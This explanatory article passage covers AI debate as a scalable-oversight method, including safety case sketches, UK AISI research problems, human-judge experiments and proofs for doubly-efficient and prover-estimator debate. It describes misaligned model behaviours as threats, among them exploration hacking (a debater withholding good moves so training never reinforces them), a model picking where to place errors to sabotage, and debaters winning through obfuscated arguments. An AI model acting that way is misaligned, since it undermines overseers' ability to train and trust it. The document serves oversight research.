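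Real training only gets near an equilibrium, so the proof can cover only slightly altered versions of M. The argument therefore also needs stability, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of subclaims do not change the final answer. Buhl and colleagues did not know how to show stability and left the space for evidence blank. If a question is unstable, the protocol they had in mind gives no answer, which is safe but not useful.

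The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions the agent takes and how many sabotage requires. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and 1% of them are bad, which is about ten. The company is fairly safe if sabotage takes 50 bad actions, but not if it takes three. Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as it could. This is prudent because learning theory usually treats the remaining errors as random, whereas UK AISI warns that a sufficiently advanced model could choose where to make them.

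| What the argument needs | What could supply it | Position in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A protocol in which obfuscated arguments lose | A proof | A new protocol, not yet published, that assumes stability |
| Debaters that do not avoid rewarding moves during training | Methods for looking inside models, with some help from learning theory | No robust method |
| Human verdicts without large systematic errors | Trial debates with people | Little data, and probably one of the hardest parts |
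| Continued training during use | Careful engineering, in a setting where a few errors do little damage | Fairly straightforward, but only where stakes are low |

The second row refers to exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a move that would earn a high reward, so that training never reinforces it. For example, a debater might withhold a good counterargument to keep people from learning about it. One proposed test freezes one debater and keeps training the other. If the frozen debater's reward barely falls, that is some evidence that the frozen debater was not exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of a reliable method a major gap.

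So even a perfect protocol would fill only one row of the table. Theory might help fill the second, but the third needs people. Buhl and colleagues did not think anyone could use their sketch to make a strong argument for a system's safety with 2025 techniques.

### The Alignment Project's problems

UK AISI wanted to turn gaps like these into problems that outside specialists could solve, and its alignment team ran the £30 million Alignment Project to fund this work. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* lists ten problems about debate protocols. Most concern prover-estimator debate, the protocol from the safety case sketch, in which one AI splits a claim into subclaims and the other gives each a probability.

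Some of the problems are about computing power. The amount the estimator needs grows with the depth of the argument, the number of subclaims at each level and the accuracy required. UK AISI asks whether anyone can remove the dependence on any of these factors, or prove that nobody can. Another problem is to find protocols that still lead to honesty when both players have less computing power.

Other theoretical questions are about fragile points in an argument. For example, a debater may have to spell out what the question means before offering evidence, and a mistake there ruins everything that follows. The existing theorems assume that everyone knows where the fragile points are, which is unrealistic for debates in ordinary language. Error correction can make a reliable computer out of unreliable parts, and UK AISI would like a similar theorem for arguments.

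Another drawback of prover-estimator debate is that the players no longer answer each other with counterarguments. UK AISI asks whether researchers could restore counterarguments and cross-examination without allowing obfuscated arguments again. Cross-examination would help with a trick that worried Buhl and colleagues, in which a debater changes a word's definition from one subclaim to the next.

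Theorists also need to define honesty before they can guarantee it. The existing theorems are about correct answers, and they guarantee nothing on questions that debate cannot settle, where it could produce any answer. A guarantee of honesty would at least give people the model's real best guess on those questions. UK AISI's initial definition roughly requires that no small program of a certain kind do much better than chance at telling correct runs of the underlying computation from incorrect ones. The idea seems to be that if such a program could expose a mistake, the model could have known about it.

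Researchers are still proving new theorems about debate. Li and colleagues worked out what recursive debate can achieve when it can only query human judgment, and then asked whether a different kind of protocol could achieve more.

### Cheap proofs and scarce definitions

Resolution expects AI to do much of this work, and argues that automated theoretical research is easier to trust than automated experiments. Software can check a proof, but a rising benchmark score is weaker evidence because the benchmark may not measure what matters.

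AI systems have become good at proving things. At its launch, Resolution pointed to an AI model's recent refutation of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem that mathematicians had stated precisely long before.

Debate theory has some questions that are just as precise. *Debate is efficient with your time* shows that if a circuit, a network of simple logic gates, can compute a function with s gates, the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits of the debate. Proving that some problem in P requires log₂(n) + 6 bits would therefore also prove that it needs a circuit of at least 8n gates, which would be a new result on a central question in the field.

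Only about three of the ten protocol problems on UK AISI's list require proving or refuting something already stated. Most of the others require a new protocol, a better notion of stability or a formal version of an intuition. A poor definition can also make a correct proof useless. The 2018 theorem about PSPACE would pass a proof checker, but it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it offers no protection against obfuscated arguments.

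Resolution's founders concede much of this. They write that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics and that models do not yet have the judgment of the best human researchers. They expect some mistakes of judgment to be very hard to catch, and they are not confident that automation will work in time. RESI, another new institute for theory, expects definitions and protocols to develop together, as they did in cryptography, where a new protocol sometimes revealed the right concept. Automation makes it easier to trust that a theorem follows from a definition, but does much less to show that the definition fits real debaters.

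Irving hopes that the missing definitions are simple, since so few people have looked for them. He wants, for example, a mathematical model of an AI that is fast and relies on many rules of thumb but isn't all-powerful, and he thinks researchers could make progress on it in six months or a year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who debated Irving in August 2026, expects that current human institutions can't align superintelligence. gustaf's *Transcript* (2026) records that Irving signalled strong disagreement.

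### Whether training can reach a safe equilibrium

A proof that every equilibrium is honest is of little use if training never reaches one. Resolution's founders raise this problem and say debate would be useless in that case.

Pfau notes that efficient convergence has been proved for convex problems, where the path downhill always leads to the best solution, but training a modern neural network is not a convex problem. For prover-estimator debate, the proof that a suitable estimator exists relies on an algorithm that takes exponential time, and UK AISI thought this was probably unavoidable without extra assumptions. Buhl and colleagues could offer only weak evidence for optimism, which was that a computer can quickly find the equilibrium of some games small enough to write out as a table. They also feared that turning a model's intuitions into step-by-step arguments might require enormous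 argument trees, the same difficulty Barnes and Christiano had found with human experts.

Resolution plans to prove guarantees under assumptions about training, rather than for real neural networks, and then to make real training match those assumptions as closely as it can. This is one reason its founders include researchers from Timaeus, an organisation that studies how neural networks learn.

The theorists also want experiments, including some with people. In its agenda, UK AISI calls for trials of prover-estimator debate with human participants, and for tests of whether small changes in what people or models say about subclaims alter the outcome. It also calls for a dataset that would show whether obfuscated arguments occur in debates between AIs. Buhl and colleagues observed that most earlier experiments had used a single set of reading-comprehension questions and very little recursion,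 so they provide little evidence about the long arguments that the theorems address.

Human bias could also undermine the safety case whatever the protocol, because M itself relies on human verdicts. Irving, himself a safety researcher, calls this a big issue. He notes that many organisations plan to use scalable oversight on automated safety research, and that the people judging that research love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

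## The case for more experiments with human judges

A theorem about debate can allow for human error only by assuming how often it happens. As Barnes explained to Filan (2021), the host of AXRP, theorists may be able to prove how a game will go if people make mistakes at one rate and debaters find problems at another. It is still an empirical question whether judges correctly settle the last, narrow disagreement when they see everything they should need to settle it. The case for more human experiments is that too few researchers have studied this question, and that most of their studies have been too shallow to answer it.

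### People in the debaters' seats

Irving and Amanda Askell, then both at OpenAI, made this case in February 2019 in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They thought most safety researchers knew machine learning but lacked the training to run experiments on people, so they appealed to psychologists, economists, political scientists and others for help. OpenAI's announcement of the paper advertised full-time jobs for social scientists.

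Irving and Askell expected debate to amplify a judge's good or bad tendencies. Debate should improve the verdicts of biased judges who are willing to change their minds when someone points out the bias, because the honest debater gains by doing so. But if judges like having their biases confirmed, training would produce debaters who confirm them. Irving and Askell guessed that debate works for judges above some threshold of ability and fails below it, but they called this threshold only an intuition and did not know which side people fall on. The threshold might also vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them.

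Since models could not yet hold a debate, Irving and Askell proposed that two people argue in front of a third. Designers of computer interfaces use a similar method, called "Wizard of Oz", in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine. Debate suits this method because it needs few people. Barnes told Filan that acting out an amplification tree with 30 questions takes 30 people, since none of them may see the whole tree, while a debate follows one branch and needs only two debaters and a judge.

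The model for this research was Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which found amateurs who forecast world events better than many professionals and stayed ahead for years. Brief training in probability also improved ordinary forecasters, and they were still better a year or two later. Irving and Askell hoped to find or train similar "superjudges". They particularly wanted to know whether skill at judging carries over from one subject to another, since researchers can test judges only on questions with known answers.

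Irving and Askell's own first attempts were informal. In one game, the debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge could not see. The debaters drew rectangles on the image, argued about what was inside them, and could each reveal a single pixel at the end. The honest player usually won, but Irving and Askell did not trust the result, because a judge could ask both players to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds. That is easy for the honest player and hard for a human liar, but it might not be hard for a trained AI.

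They also tried debates between experts in theoretical computer science. The first was about whether the problem classes P and BPP are probably equal (roughly, whether random numbers let a computer solve more problems quickly). Even the layperson who sat in on the debate picked the liar, because of a misunderstanding about the question. The judge had said so little that the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. In the next debate, about how fast quantum computers can solve a standard logic problem, the judge could ask questions throughout. That judge and everyone who later read the transcript picked the honest side. Because the two debates were on different topics, they cannot show that the judge's questions made the difference, but no complexity theorem would have predicted the first failure.

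Irving and Askell used these attempts to draw up requirements for a proper test. The experimenters must know the right answer, but the judge must find the wrong one plausible. A full argument must be too long for one debater to write out, since otherwise there is no need for a debate. The judge must be able to check some facts, and liars must not give themselves away by their tone or hesitation. The experimenters also need enough questions and people for statistical significance, since they will want to compare many versions of the rules. These requirements conflict. For example, experts who can argue about an interesting question are scarce and may have no practice at lying about it.

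### Judges who may decline to decide

The OpenAI trials of 2019 and 2020 followed from this essay, and so did an agenda Sam Bowman was pursuing with colleagues at New York University (NYU) and Anthropic. Bowman's *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (2023) described a human judge who chooses between two answers by questioning two AI debaters. The debaters know more than the judge and must back factual claims with something the judge can check, such as a scientific paper or code to run. Their reward depends on the judge's confidence, so if the judge ends up 75% sure of answer A, its defender gains a little and the opponent loses a little. The judge practises on questions with known answers and learns after each one whether the verdict was right.

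The judge may also refuse to pick a winner. If one debater argued better but left important questions open, the judge should stay at 50-50. Bowman cared more about trusting debate's answers than about getting an answer to every question, so he was willing to lose some completeness, in the theorists' terms, to protect soundness. He acknowledged that his approach does not work if the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any judge, and he thought the more ambitious version of debate still had unsolved theoretical problems.

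Many of Bowman's questions were about people. He wanted to know whether judges who had trained on many ordinary subjects would do well on one that was much harder and stranger, and whether there are kinds of argument that people keep misjudging, however often someone corrects them. He thought that such blind spots could undermine the whole approach, but he had little evidence either way, because no established scientific field seemed to cover the question.

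Bowman also wanted to test debate on harder questions, where a careful judge might spend many hours and still need the debaters. His group's debates were about long stories that the judge could see only through the debaters' quotations. Such a debate cannot run for long, because the debaters would eventually quote the whole story and the judge could just read it. The group therefore wrote GPQA, a set of questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Specialists can answer them, but scientists from other fields do poorly even after half an hour or more with Google.

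### Two standards of success

Barnes returned to the subject in June 2025, in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post introducing prover-estimator debate. She called their formal work a big accomplishment, but was "a bit less excited about pure theory work" than about getting debate protocols to work in practice. She thought research that combined the two could be helpful.

She saw two broad reasons for hope about obfuscated arguments. The first is that they may rarely come up, because people may be unable to construct them for every claim. She found it plausible that her own 2020 recipe for constructing them would fail under fairly weak assumptions about what debaters know. The second is that honest debaters may usually have a compact argument that survives small errors. She could think of counterexamples, but they might be rare. The honest players in her trials may simply have used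 poor tactics, when they could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Proofs cannot settle how often any of this happens, because it depends on the arguments that people and models have for what they know.

The other hope is a protocol that reveals whether the debaters could find a flaw if there were one. This is partly a problem for theorists, which may be why Barnes did not dismiss their work.

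Later in the exchange she said she favoured experiments in which well-trained judges engage deeply with each debate, and which test whether a protocol gets the correct answer with very high reliability. She said that testing whether debate beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin takes many debates, which forces researchers to make each one cheap and shallow.

By the usual statistical conventions, distinguishing 80% accuracy from 75% takes about a thousand judgments in each condition. That is 4,000 hours of work if each judgment takes two hours, or about 330 if each takes ten minutes. A team with a limited budget will choose the ten-minute version, with short arguments on questions that people can grasp quickly, and it is hard to hide a flaw in such arguments.

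By the stricter standard, a few careful debates can be enough to reject a protocol. If judges were right 90% of the time, they would get four or more questions out of ten wrong only about once in 80 attempts. Barnes and colleagues set their target above 90% partly because it let them change a rule and soon see whether the change had helped. Showing that a protocol is good takes many more debates. Twenty correct verdicts in a row are still compatible with an error rate as high as about 14%, and it would take about 300 without a mistake to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1%.

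The two standards also measure different things. An improvement in judge accuracy from 70% to 80% can be highly statistically significant, but the judge is still wrong in one debate out of five, and training will push a dishonest debater towards whatever wins those debates. Barnes and colleagues therefore wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage that the participants could feel.

Comparing debate formats may still be useful. Irving and Askell doubted that a finding such as "this format is right 90% of the time" would hold for much more advanced debaters, but they thought a finding that one format reliably beats another was more likely to hold. If they are right, comparisons can help researchers choose between sets of rules but cannot show that the best set is good enough.

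### What the theorists ask for

Irving, then UK AISI's chief scientist, replied to Barnes that scalable oversight experiments since the original work, on debate or otherwise, had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem" of obfuscated arguments. He thought that, as a result, too little empirical work had gone into the details. He gave no calculation and named no studies. He added that Barnes's trials differed from some later ones in having a high standard of success.

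More debates would not help if the debaters had no reason or opportunity to obfuscate, so in *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, UK AISI asks for a dataset of questions on which a dishonest system could win by obfuscating. It also asks for realistic stand-ins for future alignment problems on which larger models do no better than smaller ones, or worse.

Pfau suggested one such dataset in his exchange with Barnes. The judge has to decide whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, and only the debaters can see the book's proof. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so looking for a mistake in it doesn't help the judge. The debaters have to argue about which proof is clearer or more natural, which is a matter of mathematical taste. Pfau thought this resembled the advice people will want from AI researchers, such as which experiment to run next. He could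 not say what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* lists open questions about human verdicts and credits Irving and Askell for many of them. One is whether a confident verdict should count for more than a hesitant one, and another is whether judges do better if they discuss a case before they vote. Extra time to think may improve each verdict, but it means fewer verdicts to train on. Judges with an AI assistant may ignore it out of overconfidence or follow it too readily.

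UK AISI wants small trials of debate itself, mainly to improve the design of later trials. It also wants someone to repeat the test of cross-examination, which more recent human experiments have left out.

### The limits of human debaters

An experiment with human debaters can make a protocol look safer than it is. The protocol's safety depends on how well people judge when both sides play as well as possible, and Irving and Askell feared that human debaters would fall short of this mainly when lying, because they lack practice or dislike it. The honest side would then win because its opponent lied badly, which offers no protection against a model that lies well. Researchers can train debaters to lie better, but they may have to retrain or replace them whenever the task changes, and a better dishonest strategy may still exist.

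Barnes shares this worry. She and her colleagues wrote that even a protocol that survived their hardest questions and most devious tactics might fail against superhuman debaters. She told Filan that she did not expect to offer strong assurance against this. She hoped at least for principled arguments that a rule blocks a whole class of dishonest strategies, and developing such arguments is theoretical work.

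Human trials are therefore better for finding bad protocols than for confirming good ones. If people can exploit a protocol, a more capable model probably can too. Irving and Askell expected negative results to be more believable than positive ones, and the discovery of obfuscated arguments was a negative result.

The work is also slow and expensive. For the NYU group's study, student debaters came in for several hours a week over several months, and Bowman said the judges were still confidently wrong on 6% or 7% of the questions. Irving and Askell could not rule out that training a powerful system would take tens of thousands of people and tens of millions of short interactions. Michael (2024), who had worked on the NYU study, reported in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that models were poor at both debating and judging. He expected debate to need many people and as much investment as companies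 already put into training models on human ratings.

Models have improved much since then, which weakens one of the original reasons for using human debaters. *The cognitive science of AI alignment* (2026), a workshop for cognitive scientists, notes that AI systems increasingly outperform people in competition mathematics and coding. Human debaters may still be useful for long arguments, if Irving is right that models lose accuracy after a few turns. Experiments need human judges whether or not the debaters are human, because better debaters make it more important to know what people can be talked into.

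Experiments with people are poorly suited to one part of the problem, which is how people might come to trust knowledge that a model has picked up from its training data but cannot defend step by step. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano thought that theory or experiments on models would probably be more useful for this.

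## Protocols built to withstand obfuscated arguments

An obfuscated argument wins because the honest debater has to point to the flaw and cannot find it. Theorists have designed two protocols to address this difficulty. In doubly-efficient debate, one debater writes out every step of the argument, so the opponent can find a mistake by going through the steps. In prover-estimator debate, the opponent only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, without having to locate the mistake. Both protocols come with theorems about debaters with limited computing power.

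### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced doubly-efficient debate in 2023. The name refers to two savings: the honest debater needs little more computing power than the task itself takes, and people have to answer very few questions. The task is a program of T steps, which may be a list of instructions in plain language. Some steps call for human judgment, such as deciding whether a scientific study has a clear flaw. The basic version has three moves:

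1. Alice carries out the whole program and writes down the result of every step. Where a step calls for human judgment, she writes the answer she expects a person to give.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, asking a person at most one question. Bob wins if the step is wrong, and Alice wins if it is right.

One check is enough because a wrong final answer means that at least one written step will fail the check. If every step followed correctly from the steps it uses, the final answer would be right. In a task that would otherwise need 100,000 human judgments, people make only one. The judge needs to read only the few transcript entries that the disputed step uses.

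Bob finds the bad step by running the program himself and comparing his results with Alice's. This takes him at most on the order of T log T steps, which is not much longer than the task itself, whereas against an obfuscated argument he might have to work exponentially longer than Alice does. In this basic version of the protocol, the honest side always wins. Unlimited computing power would not help a dishonest Alice, because she still has to write a wrong entry somewhere and Bob can check every entry.

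People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version in which Alice predicts how likely a person is to say yes. In their example, a researcher asks a model to review the studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice leaves out one study and predicts a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge shows the study to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

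Later steps need a definite yes or no, so the debaters turn each probability into an answer with a coin toss that neither can rig. Each supplies a random number between 0 and 1, and they add the two and keep only the fractional part. The answer is yes if the result is no higher than Alice's probability. This deals with the random steps that the 2018 paper left open.

Small errors are harder to deal with. If Alice shifts each of T probabilities by about 1/T, no single objection will succeed, but together the shifts can change the final answer. The theorem therefore covers only programs whose outcome changes by less than K times the largest error in any human answer. The number of human answers needed grows with K², so for a program of a million steps the method saves work only if K is far below 1,000. Even when K is 1, the constants printed in the paper require about 20 million human answers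 to settle one disputed step, although the paper notes that its computer-checked proof uses different constants.

### What a full transcript costs

Doubly-efficient debate also works when Alice has to come up with a solution first, such as a plan with a step-by-step justification. It can then settle the problems in MA, with human judgment added. This means people can check arguments within Barnes and Christiano's limit with far less work, but the protocol does not go beyond that limit.

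The drawback is that Alice has to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. An AI that submits a large change to a program would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. As Li and colleagues note, an argument tree that splits into q parts at each of d levels has q^d leaves, which is 100 million for ten parts and eight levels. Doubly-efficient debate can settle such an argument by asking a human one question, but the debaters' work still grows with q^d.

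*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a model that has learned fast rules of thumb from its training data. A version of its reasoning that humans could check might be as long as the training data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice solves a problem in 10,000 of her own steps, each of which would take 10,000 steps to spell out for a person. A full transcript would have 100 million steps. If she could write down only her own steps and then spell out the one that Bob disputes, she would write 20,000. But she could then claim answers that neither debater can confirm, and Bob would again not know which step to dispute.

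The post explores one possible solution, in which Bob tests whether Alice can solve the kind of subproblem she claims to have solved. In the RSA example, he could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice which intervals contain a factor of the product. If the copy says that none does, Bob reveals the factor and exposes the lie. This works only if Bob can make up problems whose answers he knows and the copy can't tell them from the real ones.

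Bob can't always make up solved examples. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the output. If the task is to find an input that produces a fixed output, Bob can't make up a solved example any more easily than Alice can solve the original. He can make one up if each question specifies its own output, because he can pick an input first and compute the output from it. A commenter asked why Alice's copy couldn't answer "I don't know". The reply was that Bob would have to show that his problems were about as hard as the real ones, and the researchers didn't know how to formalise this usefully. They had "a different protocol with better properties", presumably prover-estimator debate.

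### Probabilities instead of accusations

Brown-Cohen and colleagues published the prover-estimator debate protocol in June 2025 and corrected it in July 2026. They compare it to code review. Finding a bug by reading someone else's code is hard, but a reviewer can often see from the structure where bugs are likely and ask for tests. Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of a change that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but the programmer who wrote it may not know where they are either.

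Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. They play d rounds in which Alice splits a claim, and then a last round in which a person judges the claim that remains. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw then produces a yes with that probability. If the draw matches Alice's answer, she earns a small starting reward.
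2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too low, too high or about right. She also splits the claim into q subclaims, whose answers settle it by a rule that both sides have accepted.
3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim. It may depend on how the earlier subclaims came out.
4. Random draws turn these probabilities into answers, and the rule combines the answers into a verdict on the claim, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. If Alice said "too low", she earns the stake for the round times the verdict minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she earns the negative of that amount, and if she said "about right", nothing.
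5. Alice picks one subclaim to continue with. Bob's probability for it becomes the one in dispute, and the stake grows by a fixed factor, ρ.
6. In the last round, a person's answer takes the place of the combined verdict.

Bob loses whatever Alice earns. Until the last round, the rewards depend only on whether Bob's new probabilities agree with his old ones, which a program can check. In the last round, Alice has to supply the evidence without seeing the rest of the debate, so she can't adjust it to fit the branch she has reached.

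In this protocol, Alice chooses which branch the debate follows, whereas in earlier versions of debate the opponent chose and lost by choosing wrongly. Alice can gain from a false argument only if she knows something about its subclaims that Bob's probabilities don't reflect.

### One hidden flaw

Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into ten subclaims that must all be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives the main claim a probability of 0% and each subclaim 90%. These probabilities are consistent because he can make the probability of each later subclaim depend on whether the earlier ones came out true or false, so that exactly one is always false.

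Alice picks a subclaim. Nine times out of ten it is true, and Bob's estimate of 90% is then too low by ten percentage points, or 1/q. If a person judged the subclaim now, Alice could say "too low" and gain 0.1 in those nine cases, but she would lose 0.9 in the tenth. Her average gain would be zero, and saying "too high" would do no better.

If Alice splits the chosen subclaim into ten more and hides any flaw again, each new part has a one in 100 chance of being false, so Bob gives each a 99% chance of being true. If the one she picks is true, he is off by one percentage point, or 1/q². By the fifth split, he gives each part 99.999%. In the older recursive debate, if Bob had guessed at every branch, he would have caught this argument once in 100,000 debates. With probabilities, he breaks even on average from the first split without ever finding the flaw. Bob can use the same approach for RSA-2048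 by giving each interval a small chance of containing a factor.

### Stability

An honest Alice needs protection against a Bob who lies about his estimates. He could spread a large error about the main claim over many subclaims, so that each estimate looks nearly right. The protocol therefore rewards her only for arguments in which small errors about the subclaims lead to a fairly small error about the main claim.

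A split is ρ-stable if errors about the subclaims grow by a factor of at most ρ when the rule combines them. For any set of probabilities that Bob might give, however his errors go together:

P[the combined answer is wrong] ≤ ρ × (the largest P[the answer to a subclaim is wrong])

A lower ρ means a more stable argument. Its value depends on the rule, as the following figures for ten true subclaims show:

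| The main claim holds if | False answers needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| all ten subclaims hold | 1 | 10 |
| at least eight hold | 3 | 3.3 |
| at least one holds | 10 | 1 |

Suppose Bob gives each of ten subclaims a 1% chance of being false. If all ten have to be true, he can arrange for no two to be false at once, which makes the combined answer wrong 10% of the time. If one true subclaim is enough, the combined answer is wrong only when all ten are false together, which happens at most 1% of the time.

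The 2025 preprint defined stability differently, which led to an error in its main theorem. The old definition applied only when Bob's probability for each subclaim was nearly right regardless of the earlier draws. It then required the error in the combined answer to be smaller than the largest subclaim error, but the theorem needed it to be less than half the largest subclaim error.

The old definition left out errors that occur together. Suppose Bob says there is a 99% chance that all ten subclaims are true and a 1% chance that all ten are false. Overall, he is only one percentage point off on each. But once the first draw comes out false, he gives the second subclaim a probability of zero, which is too far from the truth for the old definition to apply. The corrected version uses Bob's overall probability for each subclaim and allows his errors to depend on one another in any way. It also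 lets errors grow by a factor of up to ρ from one level to the next, and the stakes grow by the same factor.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem has two halves. Let V be Alice's total reward, A(x) her answer to question x, and L(x) the correct answer.

**Completeness.** Suppose Alice can correctly answer every subclaim in her tree, and every split is ρ-stable. If she plays honestly, then whatever Bob does, and however much computing power he has:

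E[V] ≥ 1/ρ^(d+1)

**Soundness.** For every strategy that Alice might use, there is a Bob of limited size against whom her average reward over all questions satisfies:

E[V] < P[A(x) = L(x)]/ρ^(d+1) + η

Here η is a margin of error, which Bob can shrink by using more computing power. If ρ is 2 and there are two rounds of splitting, an Alice who is always right earns at least 1/8, or 0.125. If she is right 60% of the time, she earns less than 0.075 plus η. As long as η is small, she does better by being right more often.

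The completeness half works because the stakes grow as fast as a lie can shrink from one round to the next. In the same game, suppose the main claim is true but Bob gives it 60%. This cuts Alice's expected starting reward from 0.125 to 0.075, leaving Bob 0.05 better off. To avoid contradicting himself in the next round, he has to give subclaim probabilities that imply a 60% chance that the main claim is true. Because of stability, at least one of them must be off by 20 percentage points or more. Alice picks that subclaim, and in the following round Bob has to be at least ten points off on one of its parts. The stake is now 1, so when a person confirms that this part is true, Bob loses 0.1 and ends up 0.05 worse off overall. Switching to honest probabilities earlier doesn't help, because he would lose 0.1 for the contradiction in that round instead.

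Together, the two halves show that training should favour correct answers if it reaches a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to the strategy that earns her the most when Bob responds about as well as he can. If each of the two completeness conditions fails on at most 1% of questions, an Alice who is close enough to this equilibrium answers fewer than 5% of questions wrongly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she learns from games against a well-prepared opponent.

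The guarantee for prover-estimator debate is weaker than the one for doubly-efficient debate in two respects. In doubly-efficient debate, an honest Bob can follow a strategy that is fixed in advance and wins on every question. The proof for prover-estimator debate constructs a Bob to answer a particular Alice, and he beats her only on average. Li and colleagues' protocol of October 2026 removes both limitations.

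### Probabilities that the prover cannot beat

The soundness half has to cover any argument Alice might invent, including ones with a more complicated structure than a single hidden flaw. The proof uses a computer science idea called outcome indistinguishability. Bob's probabilities can be wrong about individual subclaims, as long as Alice cannot distinguish answers drawn from them from the true answers.

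Formally, a test is any small program that can call on Alice's own abilities. It takes a question, Bob's probabilities and a set of answers, and returns a score between −1 and 1. Bob's probabilities pass if, for every such test, the average score on the true answers is within δ of the average score on answers drawn from his probabilities. Alice's way of choosing a subclaim and a direction is itself such a test. If Bob's probabilities pass, she can expect a reward of less than 2δ in each round, and almost all her remaining reward comes from the first draw, which favours her only as often as her answers are right.

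The proof constructs Bob by repeated correction. He begins by treating every combination of answers as equally likely. If some test can tell his probabilities from the truth, he shifts them in the direction the test reveals, and repeats. Each correction brings him closer to the truth on average, so the process stops within O(2^q/δ²) corrections.

This Bob may need to call on Alice's abilities many times. The bound on his size is proportional to:

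q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η²

where n is the length of the question. The exponential term is there because he has to keep track of a probability for every combination of answers, and q subclaims have 2^q combinations. With three subclaims, 2^(3q) is 512. With ten it is about a billion, and with 20 it is about a billion billion. The theorem therefore applies only if arguments split into a few parts at a time. That is awkward for stability, since a claim supported by 100 independent studies may be very stable, but a Bob who estimated them all at once would need more computing power than anyone could ever build. Alice would have to combine the studies in small groups over several rounds.

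The margin η also raises the bound, because it has to be smaller than the reward Alice would lose by being wrong, and that reward shrinks by a factor of ρ with every round. With a ρ of 2 and ten rounds of splitting, this alone multiplies the bound by about four million. The formula is only an upper limit, and trained debaters may need much less. Still, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' statement that Bob needs computing power comparable to Alice's holds only for arguments that are stable, not too deep, and split into few parts.

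Nobody can carry out the corrections either, because each one requires knowing the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable Bob exists, but training would have to find him by other means. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report that agents they trained on this game settled into degenerate strategies instead.

### Why instability costs usefulness and not safety

Completeness requires stability, but soundness does not. Even if Alice splits a claim in a fragile way, into subclaims that nobody can answer, the theorem guarantees that some Bob of limited size can keep her from gaining by it.

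This hurts an honest Alice when her best argument is fragile. Suppose a true claim depends on 100 subclaims all being true, and they are. The debate has one round of splitting, and the stakes are set for a ρ of 2. Bob lies and gives the main claim a probability of 0%, which deprives Alice of her starting reward of 0.25. He then gives each subclaim 99% and arranges for exactly one to come out false in every draw, so his figures are consistent with each other. Whichever subclaim Alice picks, he is off by only one percentage point, and she earns 0.01 for a correct answer and a sound argument. Training on such questions gives Alice almost no reason to answer correctly, though it doesn't reward her for lying.

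Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that developers could monitor this through Alice's average reward. A high reward would indicate that she is answering correctly, and a low one would indicate that her arguments are unstable or that she cannot answer the subclaims. This check works only if the trained Bob is about as good as the one in the proof, because Alice could earn a high reward by lying if Bob were weak.

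The rule that instability is harmless has an exception. The 2025 version of the paper proposed making fragile arguments stable by collecting many independent pieces of evidence for each claim and taking a majority vote. If the pieces of evidence share a hidden flaw, the vote can strongly favor a wrong answer, and the protocol cannot check whether they are independent. Anyone who relies on this technique needs some other reason to believe the evidence is independent, because the safety of the answers then depends on that independence.

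### Barnes's criticism

Barnes also commented under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that the new protocol should not change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She did not think the protocol solved the examples in her original post, and she found the paper's title a bit misleading because it refers to avoiding obfuscation.

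Pfau asked Barnes why, and suggested that she might already have known that obfuscated arguments should be a problem only for completeness. Barnes answered that she had always seen it that way. A judge can get soundness by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated. She and Christiano had asked for a way to recognise honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones. They did present the problem this way in 2020.

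The two examples show what she means. When Alice hides one false subclaim among 100, an honest Bob assigns a probability of 0% to the main claim and 99% to each subclaim. When all 100 subclaims are true, a lying Bob can assign the same probabilities. The debates look alike, and Alice gets almost no reward in either. Prover-estimator debate stops the obfuscated argument from winning, but the honest argument still loses.

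Barnes also objected that the definition of stability was very strong. As she understood it, the error in a claim had to be smaller than the largest error in its parts, which ruled out any argument where errors add up, including a proof in which every step has to be right. The correction relaxed this requirement, but her objection still applies to the number of debates needed before training receives a useful signal, which is now around ρ^d. If every subclaim has to hold, ρ equals q, and the number of debates is around q^d, the number of leaves in the tree. The logical tree described earlier has 1,024 leaves, so it would need about 1,000 debates. That is as many as choosing branches at random would need, and the protocol needs fewer only when an argument can tolerate some mistakes.

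Irving had agreed with her first comment, and the post had said that the paper gave one route to stability without settling whether most questions have stable arguments. When another reader asked what kind of claim might lack one, Barnes said that an argument has to be stable and compact, and that what matters is how quickly exploring the argument reveals which debater is dishonest. Irving added a third requirement, that Alice must know the answers to her own subclaims. Without this requirement, she could use an algebraic trick to rewrite almost any problem so that a lot of independent evidence supports each answer. The argument would then be stable, but neither debater could evaluate the evidence.

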